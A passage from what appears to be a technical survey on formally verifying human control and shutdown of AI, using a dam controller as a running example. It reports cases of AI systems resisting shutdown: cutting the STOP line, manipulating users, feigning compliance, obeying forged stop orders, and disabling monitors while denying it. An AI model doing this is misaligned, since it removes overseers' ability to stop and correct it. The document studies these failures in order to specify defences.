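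For the other direction, Carey and Everitt take any policy that falls short and construct values under which it does badly. Suppose a controller ignores STOP in one hour out of a thousand and is otherwise worth 1 per hour more than stopping. If an ignored STOP is worth −10,000 to the operator, and she sends STOP in exactly that hour, her average is 0.999 − 10, or about −9, whereas stopping would give 0. The penalty can be arbitrarily large, so even the rarest disobedience makes the policy obstructive. They use this argument to justify requiring obedience with probability 1.

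The requirement can be relaxed if the harm from an ignored STOP is limited. If that harm can never exceed 10, the same controller has an expected value of 0.999 − 0.01 = +0.989 per hour and passes. An engineer can often justify such a limit for one dam, because the valley contains a limited amount to damage. The limit is much harder to justify for control over a whole society, so the strict requirement is more reasonable there.

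Requiring only that the controller be beneficial would allow far too much disobedience. At the 20% fault rate, an operator who sees every fault and sends STOP each time averages 0.8 − 0.2 × 10 × q, where q is the chance that STOP fails. This average is non-negative as long as q is at most 0.4, so the controller could ignore two out of every five orders to stop a faulty plan and still be beneficial. Such a controller fails the non-obstruction test if enough different values are tried.

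But non-obstruction leaves out caution, so a control predicate needs caution as a separate condition. With the rusted crank, the plans that lose 1.2 on average still beat stopping, which loses 5, so the controller obstructs nobody by this definition. The definition compares her position with what it would be if the controller were shut down now, not with what she could have had if the controller had never let the crank rust.

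### Serving people without obeying them

An AI system could also shut down at the right times without being told to. Carey and Everitt call a policy *shutdown aligned* if it is certain to shut down in every situation where running would be worse for the person than stopping. Such a system doesn't need constant supervision, and almost the same proof as before shows that it is beneficial if it is also cautious. Every shutdown instructable policy is shutdown aligned, but the reverse is false.

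Their example is a chatbot whose makers trained it to keep people talking. Half of its users enjoy the conversation (L = 1) and half dislike it (L = 0). The chatbot decides whether to manipulate the user (m = 1) or not (m = 0). Without manipulation, users ask it to continue if they enjoy talking and to stop if they don't. Manipulation reverses the request. The request is therefore H = m XOR L, which is 1 (continue) when m and L differ and 0 (stop) when they match. The chatbot then continues (S = 1) or stops (S = 0). The user's utility is U = S(2L − 1), so continuing gives +1 to a user who enjoys the conversation and −1 to one who doesn't.

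| Policy | User who enjoys talking | User who dislikes talking | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the user alone and obey | asks to continue; it continues; +1 | asks to stop; it stops; 0 | ½ |
| Manipulate and do the opposite | asks to stop; it continues; +1 | asks to continue; it stops; 0 | ½ |

The manipulative chatbot confuses every user and disobeys every request, but everyone ends up with what they originally wanted. It is shutdown aligned and beneficial, but not obedient, because it continues under do(H = 0). The dam controller that ignores orders and guesses correctly what people want is a simpler example of the same behavior.

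The difference shows when users' values change. Suppose users make the same requests but now care only about not being ignored, and lose 1 whenever they ask the chatbot to stop and it continues. The manipulative chatbot ignores the half of users who enjoy talking, for an average of −½, while shutting it down would give 0. The obedient chatbot never ignores anyone and scores 0. It still works after the change because, unlike the manipulative chatbot's alignment, its obedience doesn't depend on having been right about users' original values.

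Carey and Everitt also identify when alignment leads to obedience. A shutdown aligned policy is at least weakly shutdown instructable if it doesn't always shut down, its decision reliably determines whether it shuts down, it is cautious, and it is uncertain enough about the person's values. The last condition means that whenever the person asks it to stop, or fails to be vigilant, it can't rule out that stopping is better. It can then be sure of stopping when it should only if it leaves her able to give the right order and follows it. This result is more reassuring for AI systems that know little about people than for those that predict people's wishes well, because a system's need for her order disappears along with its uncertainty.

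A system can also be certain and wrong. *Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* is a method in which an AI system maximises a person's utility while learning from the person's behaviour what that utility is. In Carey and Everitt's test case, a person wants one of three things. The system can scramble the person's request and then undo the scrambling to work out what they wanted, which gives slightly more utility than leaving the request alone. But to do this, it has to know whether this particular person's requests get scrambled or stay accurate. The person's average utility is above ⅔ if the system's assumption is right, but −⅔ if it is wrong, which is worse than shutting the system down. Leaving the request alone and following it gives ⅔ either way, so the person loses only a little utility by not relying on the system's assumption.

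### Doing without the human utility function

Vigilance and caution are both defined using U, the person's true utility function. Carey and Everitt note that if someone could write U down, they could build an AI system that maximises it, and orders would be much less useful. More seriously, relying on U is a problem because a system that accepts correction is supposed to protect people when its designers have got U wrong. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises an ordinary reward subject to the three conditions. It yields a shutdown instructable policy by construction, if one exists, but its designers have to specify how to recognise vigilance and caution.

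The objection does not apply to obedience. To test obedience at the dam, the verifier sets the order to STOP with the gate at each of its four positions and checks that the controller switches off every time. It can test the other orders by checking that the gate goes to position k under do(order = k) for each k from 0 to 3. The drought case passes this test because the gate still moves, but the cut line case fails. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes a way to build obedient systems by modifying nearly any goal so that an AI system pursuing it accepts updates. The system pursues the reward it predicts it would get if it could prevent updates without losing any reward, so it gains nothing by preventing them. This produced corrigible behaviour in simple grid worlds and in language models that received the idea through their prompts.

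The test of obedience needs a definition of shutdown. Pulling the plug is enough for a simple machine, but suddenly switching off a system that runs an electricity network may be dangerous, and switching off one that has passed its work to other AI systems may achieve nothing. Carey and Everitt suggest that an ideal shutdown would end the system's influence on the world and responsibly return control to the user. It is hard to define which influence must end, though. Water that the dam controller released before shutting down is still in the valley afterwards, but few people would count that as a failure to shut down.

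They point to attainable utility preservation and similar penalties for caution. These don't require U, but they depend on the AI system's options rather than the operator's. The operator's empowerment after a STOP is a closer substitute, and it also differs between a working crank and a rusted one. To use it, the specification's author has to say which outcomes count, but not how good each one is.

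Vigilance is harder to replace. Carey and Everitt mention AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan, systems trained to explain the consequences of their plans, and tools for finding signs of lying inside a model. They expect some of these methods to fall short of ensuring vigilance with probability 1. A verifier could instead test the reports directly by setting the plan to "faulty", then to "sound", and checking that the operator sees the difference. This test catches the controller that hides faults in 5% of plans, which the vigilance condition did not rule out. Someone still has to list the facts the operator must be able to see, and the controller could hide anything left off the list.

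Nayebi objects that causal approaches like Carey and Everitt's assume access to an explicit human utility baseline, and replaces that baseline with five separate scores. In order of priority, they reward the AI system for waiting for a human decision, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, avoiding large or irreversible effects, and doing its task. The scores' weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh disobedience. In a one-step game with an off-switch, every optimal policy under these scores defers to the person and sends only true messages.

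That last guarantee is weaker than it appears, because the system can get the maximum truthfulness score by sending no messages. A dam controller could therefore say nothing about its faulty plans without lowering its score. To prove that the person benefits, Nayebi still has to assume vigilance and caution. The scores can be computed without U, but without it there is no proof that obeying the person turns out well for her.

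A compromise is to check the conditions for a range of utility functions instead of one. Suppose the town can't agree on how bad a faulty plan is, but everyone puts the harm between 5 and 20. At a fault rate of 5%, running every plan blind is worth +0.45 if the harm is 10, but 0.95 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.05 if it is 20. An operator who runs every plan is therefore not vigilant under some utility functions in the range, so the verifier rejects the controller that hides faults. The range only has to contain her true values. But if it is too wide, only an operator who stops everything she doesn't fully understand will count as vigilant.

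### How much of the outcome is due to the person

The three conditions give a yes or a no, but people often want to know how much control someone has. One simple measure of degree is the difference that her order makes to the chance of shutdown:

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) − P(S = 0 | do(H = 1))

The difference is 1 for Monday's controller and 0 for Tuesday's. If STOP fails one time in a hundred and the controller never stops otherwise, the difference is 0.99. With the cut line and the lightning guard, it is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. In this last case, the difference computed from the logs would be 1, because the controller shut down after every STOP and at no other time.

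Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure something else, the share of an outcome that is due to the human and not to the machine:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Here H means uncertainty in bits, not the operator's order. Z is what the combined system finally does, and Y is everything the automation measured, concluded and selected. The share is 0 if knowing Y leaves no doubt about Z, and 1 if Y gives no information about Z.

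Suppose the controller recommends running or stopping a plan equally often, and the operator makes the final decision. If she follows its advice 90% of the time, whatever the advice is, H(Z) is 1 bit and H(Z | Y) is 0.47 bits, so her share is 47%. If she follows it 99% of the time, her share is 8%, even though she can always overrule the controller. Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon system in which a person can always override the machine's classification of a target. They find that the human share is often low even when people have major functions, and conclude that broad policies of keeping a human "in the loop" are misleading.

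This is a useful warning about how much people with formal authority contribute, and it matches the worry about the slow hand-over, in which staff gradually stop making any difference. As a control predicate, however, the share has the same defect as effective empowerment, because it depends on what people usually do. An operator who carefully checks excellent advice and then follows it scores close to 0, while one who ignores the advice and tosses a coin scores 100%. If an operator orders the same thing every day, Z never varies and the share is undefined, since it is 0 divided by 0.

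The share also depends on which variables count as automation. When the controls work, the position that the controller sets is a copy of her order. If Y includes that position, then Y determines Z completely and her share is 0, even though she decided everything. Y should therefore include only what the controller itself contributes. The model also assumes no noise inside the system, so that any remaining uncertainty must come from the person. A gate that jams at random would violate this assumption and raise her share. Douer and Meyer also assume stable conditions and full knowledge of how the human and the machine behave, and they call the model an initial step. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) also computes the share from people's observed behaviour, since real operators may not behave like the rational ones in the theory.

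Douer and Meyer contrast their model with an older measure of responsibility for a single past event. Under that measure, a person's responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make the person's action decisive. If the operator and an automatic flood alarm both send STOP, and either is enough, her order becomes decisive once the alarm is silent, so N is 1 and her responsibility is ½. With three such alarms it would be ¼. Douer and Meyer find this measure of limited use for design because it is deterministic and requires a known outcome. It also falls as alarms are added, even though a town with three alarms is safer than a town with none and the operator is just as able to stop the controller.

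### Where intervention tests fail

The result of an intervention is only as reliable as the diagram used to compute it. Carey (2024) notes in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* that experts sometimes know which variables affect which without knowing the exact numbers, and sometimes don't know even that. Some situations also don't fit a fixed diagram, because what causes what depends on earlier events. If the dam's diagram leaves out a second program that keeps moving the gate after the controller switches off, S = 0 in the model doesn't mean that the AI has stopped in reality.

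The conditions also permit some manipulation. A vigilant person lets the system run as long as its overall effect is better than stopping it, so the system can get away with abuse if its useful work outweighs the harm. Carey and Everitt imagine an AI system that cures cancer while manipulating its overseer into giving it more computing power. A dam controller with honest reports, whose plans yield 0.95 on average, could talk the operator into a favour that leaves the town 0.9 worse off and still pass all three conditions. Corrigibility, as AI safety researchers originally described it, would forbid the attempt. Carey and Everitt chose to judge behaviour instead of intentions so that a tester can apply the definition without looking inside the system.

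Their model covers a single decision to stop. They suggest treating it as a snapshot and posing a separate shutdown problem for each moment. A controller can pass the test at one moment and disable the switch later, so a specification also needs formulas that cover the whole course of events. The intervention do(H = 0) also sets the operator's order regardless of what would have led her to it, so a controller that has talked her out of ever sending STOP passes the obedience test as easily as one that hasn't influenced her.

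## Requiring that shutdown and override always remain possible

Engineers write requirements about sequences of events in *temporal logics*, which add terms like "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. *Computation tree logic* (CTL), which Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson introduced in 1981, treats the future as a tree that branches wherever more than one thing can happen next. A CTL formula can therefore require that shutdown stay possible even if nobody ever orders it.

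### Shutdown that depends on the controller's help

Three states of the dam are enough to test this requirement. In On, the controller is running and the STOP line works. In Cut, the controller is running but the line is dead. In Off, the controller has shut down. The dam can stay in any state from one hour to the next, and three moves between states are possible.

| From | To | Who can cause the move |
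|---|---|---|
| On | Off | the operator, by sending STOP |
| On | Cut | the controller, by cutting the line |
| Cut | On | the controller, by restoring the line |

A CTL formula puts two letters in front of a condition. The first is A for "on every path from here" or E for "on at least one path". The second is X for "in the next state", F for "now or at some later time", or G for "now and at all later times".

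| Formula | Meaning | On | Cut | Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EF off | some path leads to Off | true | true | true |
| AF off | every path leads to Off | false | false | true |
| EX off | Off can be the next state | true | false | true |

A verifier finds the states where EF off is true by working backwards. It starts with Off, adds On because a move leads from On to Off, and then Cut because a move leads from Cut to On. That covers all three states, so AG EF off is true of this dam. This formula is the usual way to write "shutdown always remains possible". *Reactive Synthesis* (Khalimov, 2018) uses it with "reset" in place of "off" to illustrate what CTL can express.

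But an operator in Cut can do nothing, because her only path to Off begins with the controller restoring the line. *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* (Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby, 2008) explains that E covers what all the parties could bring about together, and A covers what happens whatever they do. AG EF off can therefore hold even when shutdown depends on the controller's cooperation, while AG AF off requires the controller to shut down eventually even if the operator is happy to leave it running. She needs something between the two, a path to Off that she can force by herself, and CTL has no symbol for that.

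AG EX off requires Off to be one step away at all times. It is false of this dam, as it should be, but partly by luck. If the controller could also switch itself off directly from Cut, EX off would be true there even though the operator would be as helpless as before.

AG EF off is still worth checking because it is false in the worst kind of loss, where not even the controller could make shutdown possible again. For example, if the controller burned the line beyond repair, no move would lead out of Cut, so the formula would be false.

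It also works much better when the verifier knows the controller's policy. The controller's moves are then fixed, and if chance plays no part, the only branches left are the operator's choices. EF off is false in Cut if the policy is to cut the line and never restore it. If the policy is instead to cut the line every evening and restore it every morning, EF off is true all night because the operator only has to wait, although the river may be rising too fast for waiting to be safe.

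### Promises about requests that never come

Another candidate is AG(request → AF off), meaning that whenever someone requests shutdown, shutdown is certain to follow. This formula is true of any system in which no request ever occurs, which logicians call being *vacuously* true. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, use almost the same formula as their standard example and cite an IBM research group's experience from the 1990s. When the group first verified a new hardware design, about 20% of its specifications passed vacuously, and every vacuous pass pointed to a real problem.

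Suppose the model of the dam records a request only when the order reaches the controller. If the controller cuts the line, no order arrives and no request is recorded, so the formula is vacuously true even though it should forbid cutting the line.

A verifier can detect vacuity by replacing AF off with "false" and checking again. If AG(request → false) is also true, the original formula held only because requests never occur. But a single possible request is enough to pass this check, so a controller that takes orders on Monday and cuts the line on Tuesday would pass. A better repair is to record the request when the operator presses the button, and to let her press it in every state of the model. The formula then fails in Cut, because she can press STOP there and the dam can stay in Cut forever.

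Logs can also be vacuous. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) defines a log as vacuous for a request-and-response rule if the request never happens in it. For example, if the operator never sends STOP on a given day, that day's log vacuously satisfies the rule that every STOP must take effect within the hour. Commercial verification tools now routinely check for vacuity, but *Bounded Loops* (2026) finds no equivalent in the software that runs today's AI agents, where hand-written tests determine whether a task is complete.

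### Why linear-time logic cannot express the possibility of shutdown

Many verification tools use *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. An LTL formula describes a single path, and a system satisfies the formula if all its paths do. LTL can express the rule about requests as G(request → F off), but not AG EF off.

No LTL formula is true of exactly the systems in which shutdown always remains possible. The proof compares two small dams. The first has only the states On and Off, and the operator can move it from On to Off by sending STOP, so AG EF off is true of it. The second is the same except that STOP does nothing, so its only path stays in On forever and AG EF off is false. That path also exists in the first dam, where it represents an operator who never sends STOP. Any LTL formula that is true of the first dam is true on all its paths, including this one,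 so it is also true of the second dam. Gurfinkel and Chechik give the general theorem that a formula whose path quantifiers are all A stays true when a system loses some of its possible behaviours, which can include those in which the operator shuts it down.

Khalimov's method avoids this problem when a computer designs the controller from the specification. It adds outputs to the system that show how each required possibility could come about, and an LTL formula then checks them. A dam controller built this way would always display the next step towards shutdown, and the formula would require that following the displayed steps always ends in Off.

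### Deadlines and probabilities

Suppose the valley floods three hours after the controller starts to misbehave, unless the operator takes over and spends an hour at the crank. STOP must then work within two hours, but AF off doesn't specify a deadline. In a model with a finite number of states, it guarantees only that shutdown takes fewer steps than there are states, because a path that revisited a state before reaching Off could loop forever. With a million states, shutdown could take almost a million steps.

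*Probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL) replaces A and E with a required probability and, in the version that *Bounded Satisfiability for PCTL* (2012) defines, allows a limit on the number of steps. With one step per hour, the requirement on the state that follows a STOP order is

P≥0.9999 [dry U≤2 off].

Here U means "until", not utility. The formula is true if, with a probability of at least 0.9999, the controller is off within two hours and the valley stays dry until then. Requiring the valley to stay dry excludes a controller that floods the town just before it obeys, a case that the earlier measure of how many policies people can install did not exclude.

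If each attempt to stop the controller takes an hour and fails once in a hundred, two independent attempts both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The operator succeeds with probability 0.9999, which is just enough. But the attempts may not be independent. If there is one chance in a thousand that something has disabled both, the probability of failure rises to 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001, or about 0.0011, which is eleven times as high. Repeating an order over the same line gives little protection if the controller has cut that line, so the second attempt should use a separate route, such as a switch that turns off the power.

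The two-hour deadline also assumes she notices the problem at once. Her reports arrive hourly, so she may lose the first hour. That leaves one hour for STOP and one for the crank. With a single attempt, her chance of failure rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The deadline should therefore run from the start of the danger, not from the order.

The probability also depends on which choices the model leaves open. As *Debugging of Markov Decision Processes (MDPs) Models* (2016) explains, a model with open choices has a minimum and a maximum probability of reaching a state, taken over all the ways of making those choices, rather than a single probability. If the controller's choices are open, the minimum for the dam is 0, because the controller can cut the line before the order arrives. The minimum is also 0 if the operator's choices are open, even with an obedient controller, because she may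 never send STOP. The verifier should therefore set the order to STOP by intervention and use the controller's actual policy if it is known.

### Testing the switch in each state

Nayebi proposes a test that does without paths. Let f(S, a, h) be the state that follows S when the AI system does a and the person replies h. The off-switch is functional in S exactly when

f(S, wait, OFF) ∈ S_sd,

where S_sd is the set of shutdown states. In other words, if the AI system waits for an answer and the person answers OFF, the result is a shutdown. If Off is the only shutdown state, the switch is functional in On and Off but not in Cut, which is right in all three. AG functional, the requirement that the switch work in every reachable state, is therefore false if the controller can reach Cut and true under a policy that never goes there.

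Read literally, however, Nayebi's definition of S_sd makes the test impossible to fail, because it counts every state that an OFF move leads to as a shutdown state. If an OFF move from Cut leaves the dam in Cut, then Cut is itself a shutdown state, and the switch counts as functional there. The specification has to define shutdown separately, by what is still running and who is moving the gate.

The test also assumes that the controller waits for an answer. A controller that acts without asking can pass it in every state, so a specification must also require obedience. The test covers only one step. An extended version would set the order to STOP in each reachable state and require shutdown within two hours with probability 0.9999.

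Nayebi uses the test to reward an AI system for preserving its switch. The system receives a penalty equal to the size of any change, whether an increase or a decrease, in its own estimate of the expected value of "functional". A controller therefore loses as much for restoring a broken line as for cutting a working one, and loses nothing for leaving a broken line as it is. Penalising the system only for decreases would fix this.

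People can also lose the ability to manage without the controller while the switch still works, as in the slow hand-over. For gradual losses, Nayebi adds a meter that runs from 0 (full control) to 1 (none). Each action raises the meter by an amount the designer sets, and the AI system may not do anything that raises it more than doing nothing would. If losing each of the staff's thirty skills adds 1/30, the meter reaches 1 on day 30. The accompanying theorem gives only a weak guarantee. If the AI system otherwise behaves well, the chance that the meter passes a level λ within T steps is at most exp(−λ²/2T), which is 98% for λ = 0.9 and T = 24.

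### Requirements on what the AI system wants

Much of the literature on shutdown sets requirements for the AI system's motives rather than for the shutdown switch. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) compares the main versions of these requirements. In 2015, Soares and colleagues asked for systems that tolerate or assist correction, do not manipulate their programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct them. Thornley's narrower 2024 version requires the system to shut down when someone presses the button, to neither prevent nor cause the pressing, and to otherwise pursue its goals competently.

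Thornley also proved that, under six assumptions about preferences, agents rarely leave the button alone. Suppose a controller values carrying on at 10 and being shut down at 4, and the operator will press the button with probability 0.1. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, and blocking it is worth 10, so the controller blocks it. If shutdown were worth 12, the controller would press the button itself. One of the six assumptions is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad thinks some natural solutions reject this assumption while others are compatible with it. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that prefers to eat something disgusting until it is told to drop it, and then prefers to drop it.

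Simple rewards and penalties can also give an agent a reason to manipulate shutdown requests. Hudson describes an agent that must cross a tile where it may receive a shutdown request. If its designers penalise refusing the request, the agent first detours to a button that blocks requests. If they reward accepting it, the agent loops back to provoke one. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the best actions would be the same even if the goal were guaranteed to survive every update sent through the proper channels. Such a goal still gives the agent no reason to avoid blocking updates when doing so doesn't reduce its reward, so Hudson advises designers to make interference with the update channel reduce that reward at least slightly.

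An AI system that is unsure what people want has a reason to keep its off switch, because an order to stop is evidence about their wishes. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out, as the inventors of this argument did, that a system that can get the same information elsewhere may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. A dam controller with access to the operator's diary could end up in the same position as the controller in Right guess.

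*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) examines the opposite design, an AI system whose goal is to be shut down. Once the system can break out of an inner enclosure, it presses a button that ends its run, which warns people before more dangerous abilities appear. A proof that this is safe would have to assume that people foresaw all the dangerous abilities, that abilities don't increase suddenly, that the system actually pursues the goal, and that people stop building stronger systems after the warning. Thornley's rule against causing shutdown forbids this design. Thorstad drops that rule because a system about to cause a catastrophe perhaps should encourage people to stop it.

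Thorstad also limits the problem to stopping systems whose actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, and argues that existing solutions to the wider problem reduce performance too much. Hudson claims to avoid this loss entirely. Thorstad's narrower requirement is too weak for a control predicate, because someone has to judge whether a catastrophe is coming, and the operator needs STOP most when the controller judges wrongly.

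A control predicate should test whether the operator's switch works, whatever the controller's motives. The operator loses her switch if rats gnaw through the STOP line, even when the controller is well-meaning, and she keeps it if a hostile controller cannot reach the line. Motives still matter for anything the model leaves out. Hudson argues that designers cannot list every way of blocking a shutdown order, and a controller with no wish to block it is safer against the ways they missed.

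### What "off" has to include

A formula about shutdown is only as good as its definition of "off", and stopping the main program is not enough.

| What may remain after the main program stops | Condition to add to "off" |
|---|---|
| a copy on another machine | no copy is running |
| a helper program that the controller started | every such program has stopped |
| a timer that restarts the controller | the controller stays off until the operator restarts it |
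| a flood siren that relies on the controller's readings | the siren has another source of readings |
| the job of setting the gate | a trained person is at a working crank |

Nayebi adds a list of all active subagents (helper programs) to the state and requires each of them to meet the same shutdown conditions. The proof relies on each subagent inheriting the original system's scores, because no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever break the conditions. Hudson similarly calls a goal *recursively corrigible* if it is corrigible and gives the agent a reason to create only agents whose goals are recursively corrigible too.

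Each additional program makes the probability requirement harder to meet. If the controller has three helpers and each of the four programs stops in time with probability 0.9999, independently of the others, all four stop in time with probability 0.9996. To raise that to 0.9999, each program would need a probability of about 0.999975. Keeping the controller stoppable therefore includes limiting how many programs it may start.

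The last two rows of the table concern systems and people that depend on the controller. If "off" includes these rows, Costly stop fails the test because the dam can never reach "off" with a rusted crank. But an orderly hand-over takes time, and a controller could use it as an excuse to keep running. The dam could therefore have two shutdown orders. One would cut the power at once and leave the gate where it is. The other would give the controller up to two hours to move the gate to a safe position, pass on its readings and wait until someone is at the crank. The operator must be able to switch from the slow order to the fast one at any moment, and the crank must work without the controller's help in case she does.

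### How current agents respond

Recent tests suggest that designers should include the move from On to Cut in their models. In *SURVAIVAL*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents from six developers decisions about their own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. Across 15 AI models, the agents acted to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome in 26.4% of trials. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. By type of decision, it was highest, at 69%, for giving up access or computing power. In 43% of the cases of resistance, the agent appeared to comply in conversation but never took the step it had promised or claimed to have taken. The formal model should therefore set "off" by measuring what is running, never by the controller's reply.

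Plain orders to stop work meet much less resistance. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) interrupted seven models during programming tasks and gave them a way to verify that the order was genuine. The models failed to comply with 0.8% to 3.6% of orders, depending on the set of tasks, and the worst result for a single model was 11.7%. The overall rates are low for an office assistant, but they are 80 to 360 times the 0.01% allowed for the dam. Some agents confirmed that an order was genuine and still carried on, often to finish their work. Repeating the order may not help much, because a model that puts its task first may well do so again.

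A low refusal rate can be a weakness if the agent has no way to verify orders. Biyani and colleagues also hid false orders to stop in files that the agents read during their tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of the 32 false orders. Fable 5 obeyed only one, but it ignored 23% of the genuine orders on the same set of tasks. If anyone can shut down a dam with a forged message, the operator doesn't control it either, so the specification should also require that the controller stop only on a genuine order or a real fault.

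Thorstad urges caution in drawing conclusions about catastrophes from such results. In an earlier experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, three leading models kept working past a shutdown warning in 88% to 95% of runs, but clearer instructions removed most or all of the resistance in two of them. The task was harmless, so the experiment could not show what the models would do when the stakes were high. These are fair objections to predicting disaster from the figures, but a verifier only needs some evidence of which actions to include in the world model.

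Agents have also disabled monitoring outside experiments. The Korea Times (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, reported two cases from OpenAI's internal coding work that October. One agent, told not to send chat messages, switched off security alerts. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor and told the programmer it had not. OpenAI could not say whether the agents had followed instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring.

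Neither agent refused an order to stop, so a formula covering only the STOP line would have missed both cases. The test for a functional switch can be adapted to monitoring. A monitor is functional in a state if a fault introduced there by hand would produce an alert that reaches a person in time. At the dam, the alert must arrive within the first hour to leave the operator an hour for STOP and another for the crank.

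## Defining control held by a group

The formula AG EF off can be true even if the operator needs the controller's help to bring about shutdown. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, call this "collaborative possibility". They contrast it with "adversarial possibility", which is what some of the parties can bring about no matter what the rest do. Their logic, ATL, adds an operator for adversarial possibility. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F off is true when the group C has a plan that ends in shutdown no matter what anyone outside C does. C can be one person, a board or a whole population.

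Marc Pauly independently developed a similar operator at about the same time. According to *The temporal logic of coalitional goal assignments in concurrent multi-player games* (2020), his coalition logic covers only what a group can ensure in the next step, while ATL also covers "always" and "until".

### What the operator can force alone

ATL formulas describe a *concurrent game structure*, which consists of a set of players, a set of states, the moves open to each player in each state, and a function that gives the next state for every combination of moves. The world model used so far is nearly a concurrent game structure, because its transition function takes both the operator's action and the controller's. The main difference is that a concurrent game structure has no probabilities, so modeling a gate that sometimes jams requires an extra player, chance, which belongs to no group.

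To treat the three-state dam (On, Cut and Off) as a game, we must specify what happens if the operator sends STOP in the same hour that the controller cuts the line. If the cut comes first, the controller can defeat every STOP by cutting in that hour, so the operator cannot force a shutdown even from On. The rest of this section assumes that STOP gets through first, so the operator can force a shutdown from On.

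| Formula | Who has to cooperate | On | Cut | Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨operator, controller⟩⟩F off, the same as EF off | both | true | true | true |
| ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off | the operator | true | false | true |
| ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩F off, the same as AF off | nobody | false | false | true |

The middle row is the one that CTL cannot express. To compute it, the verifier starts with Off and adds every state in which the operator has a move that leads into the set whatever the controller does. This adds On but not Cut, because from Cut the controller can leave the line dead forever.

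The repaired requirement is AG⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off, meaning that the operator can force a shutdown from every state the dam might reach. It is false of this dam, as it should be, and becomes true if she gets a power switch that the controller cannot touch. But it is also false if she could wreck that switch herself, because AG includes states she reaches by her own mistakes. By this requirement, the staff would already have lost control on the first day of the slow hand-over, because they could give up their skills later.

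A weaker version, ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩G⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off, requires only that she can keep her power to stop the controller. However, it is true in On for a bad reason: she can keep the power by sending STOP at once, before the controller cuts the line. A better formula for a dam in use is

⟨⟨operator⟩⟩G(running ∧ ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off).

This means the operator can leave the controller running as long as she likes without losing the power to stop it. The statement is false in On, where she has to use that power or risk losing it. If we substitute the staff for the operator, and "off" includes having a trained person at a working crank, the statement is true on the first day of the hand-over, when the staff can still refuse to give up their skills, and false on the last day.

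### Against any AI policy, or against the one installed

⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off is true when the operator can stop the controller whatever software it runs. A verifier can instead fix the controller's policy and check whether her orders work given that policy. Either property can hold without the other. Monday's software carries out her orders, but if STOP runs through that software, she could not force a shutdown after someone replaced it. Tuesday's software ignores her orders, but she could still stop it at any time if there were a power switch on the wall.

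For stopping, people should usually be able to force the result whatever the machine's policy, because an update, an attacker or further training can change the policy, and the verifier may have misjudged what a neural network will do. For ordinary requests, such as gate positions, it is enough that people's orders work under the installed policy, because requiring people to be able to force every result would rule out most useful machines. But a proof about one policy no longer applies when the policy changes, so every update needs a new proof.

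When the policy is fixed, the verifier should still test the STOP order itself. The operator is then the only player left to move, so ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off means only that some sequence of her actions leads to Off. A controller that ignores STOP but shuts down whenever she orders positions 0, 3, 0 and 3 in a row would satisfy this formula. It would fail a test that sets the order to STOP by intervention, as the test of obedience does.

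She may also be able to beat each policy with a different plan but have no single plan that beats them all. Suppose STOP can travel along either of two wires, she can use one per hour, and the controller can block one per hour. If she knew which wire it would block, she would use the other. But no fixed choice works against every policy, so she cannot force a shutdown. The controller cannot be sure of preventing a shutdown either, because she may pick the free wire. Alur and colleagues give an example with the same structure and note that such stalemates cannot occur in games where the players take turns. If she tossed a coin each hour to choose a wire, she would have a 75% chance of success within two hours, but she would need 14 hours to reach the 99.99% that the dam's specification required.

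"Any policy" also needs limits, since a controller that can do anything can disable any switch. Catta, Galimullin and Mittelmann (2026), in *On Angels and Demons*, model such limits with two players. The demon permanently removes transitions up to a fixed total cost per step, and the angel adds them. Suppose cutting a STOP wire takes the controller 2 units of effort, disabling the power switch takes 5, and the controller has 4 units per hour. It can never disable the switch. But it could cut three separate wires within two hours because its budget renews each hour, so adding easily cut wires only delays it. A repair crew corresponds to the angel. Catta and colleagues point out that adding an option doesn't force anyone to take it. That is enough for a control predicate, which only requires the repaired STOP line to be available.

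### A board of three

Suppose a board of three, rather than one operator, decides whether to send STOP. Members whom the controller has won over count as on its side, so the formula has to be true of the free members alone. If the rule requires two votes, any two free members can force a shutdown, but no member can do so alone. A measure that adds up individual power would therefore miss the group's power.

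Suppose the controller has captured each member with probability 0.1, independently of the others. If one vote is enough, the board loses the power to stop only when all three members are captured, which has probability 0.1³ = 0.001. If two votes are needed, it loses the power when at least two members are captured, which has probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. If all three votes are needed, it loses the power when at least one member is captured, which has probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

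Requiring fewer votes makes mistaken shutdowns more likely. If each member wrongly votes to stop with probability 0.1, again independently, the probabilities of a mistaken shutdown are the same three figures in reverse order.

| Votes needed | Chance that the power to stop is lost | Chance of a mistaken stop |
|---|---|---|
| one | 0.001 | 0.271 |
| two | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| three | 0.271 | 0.001 |

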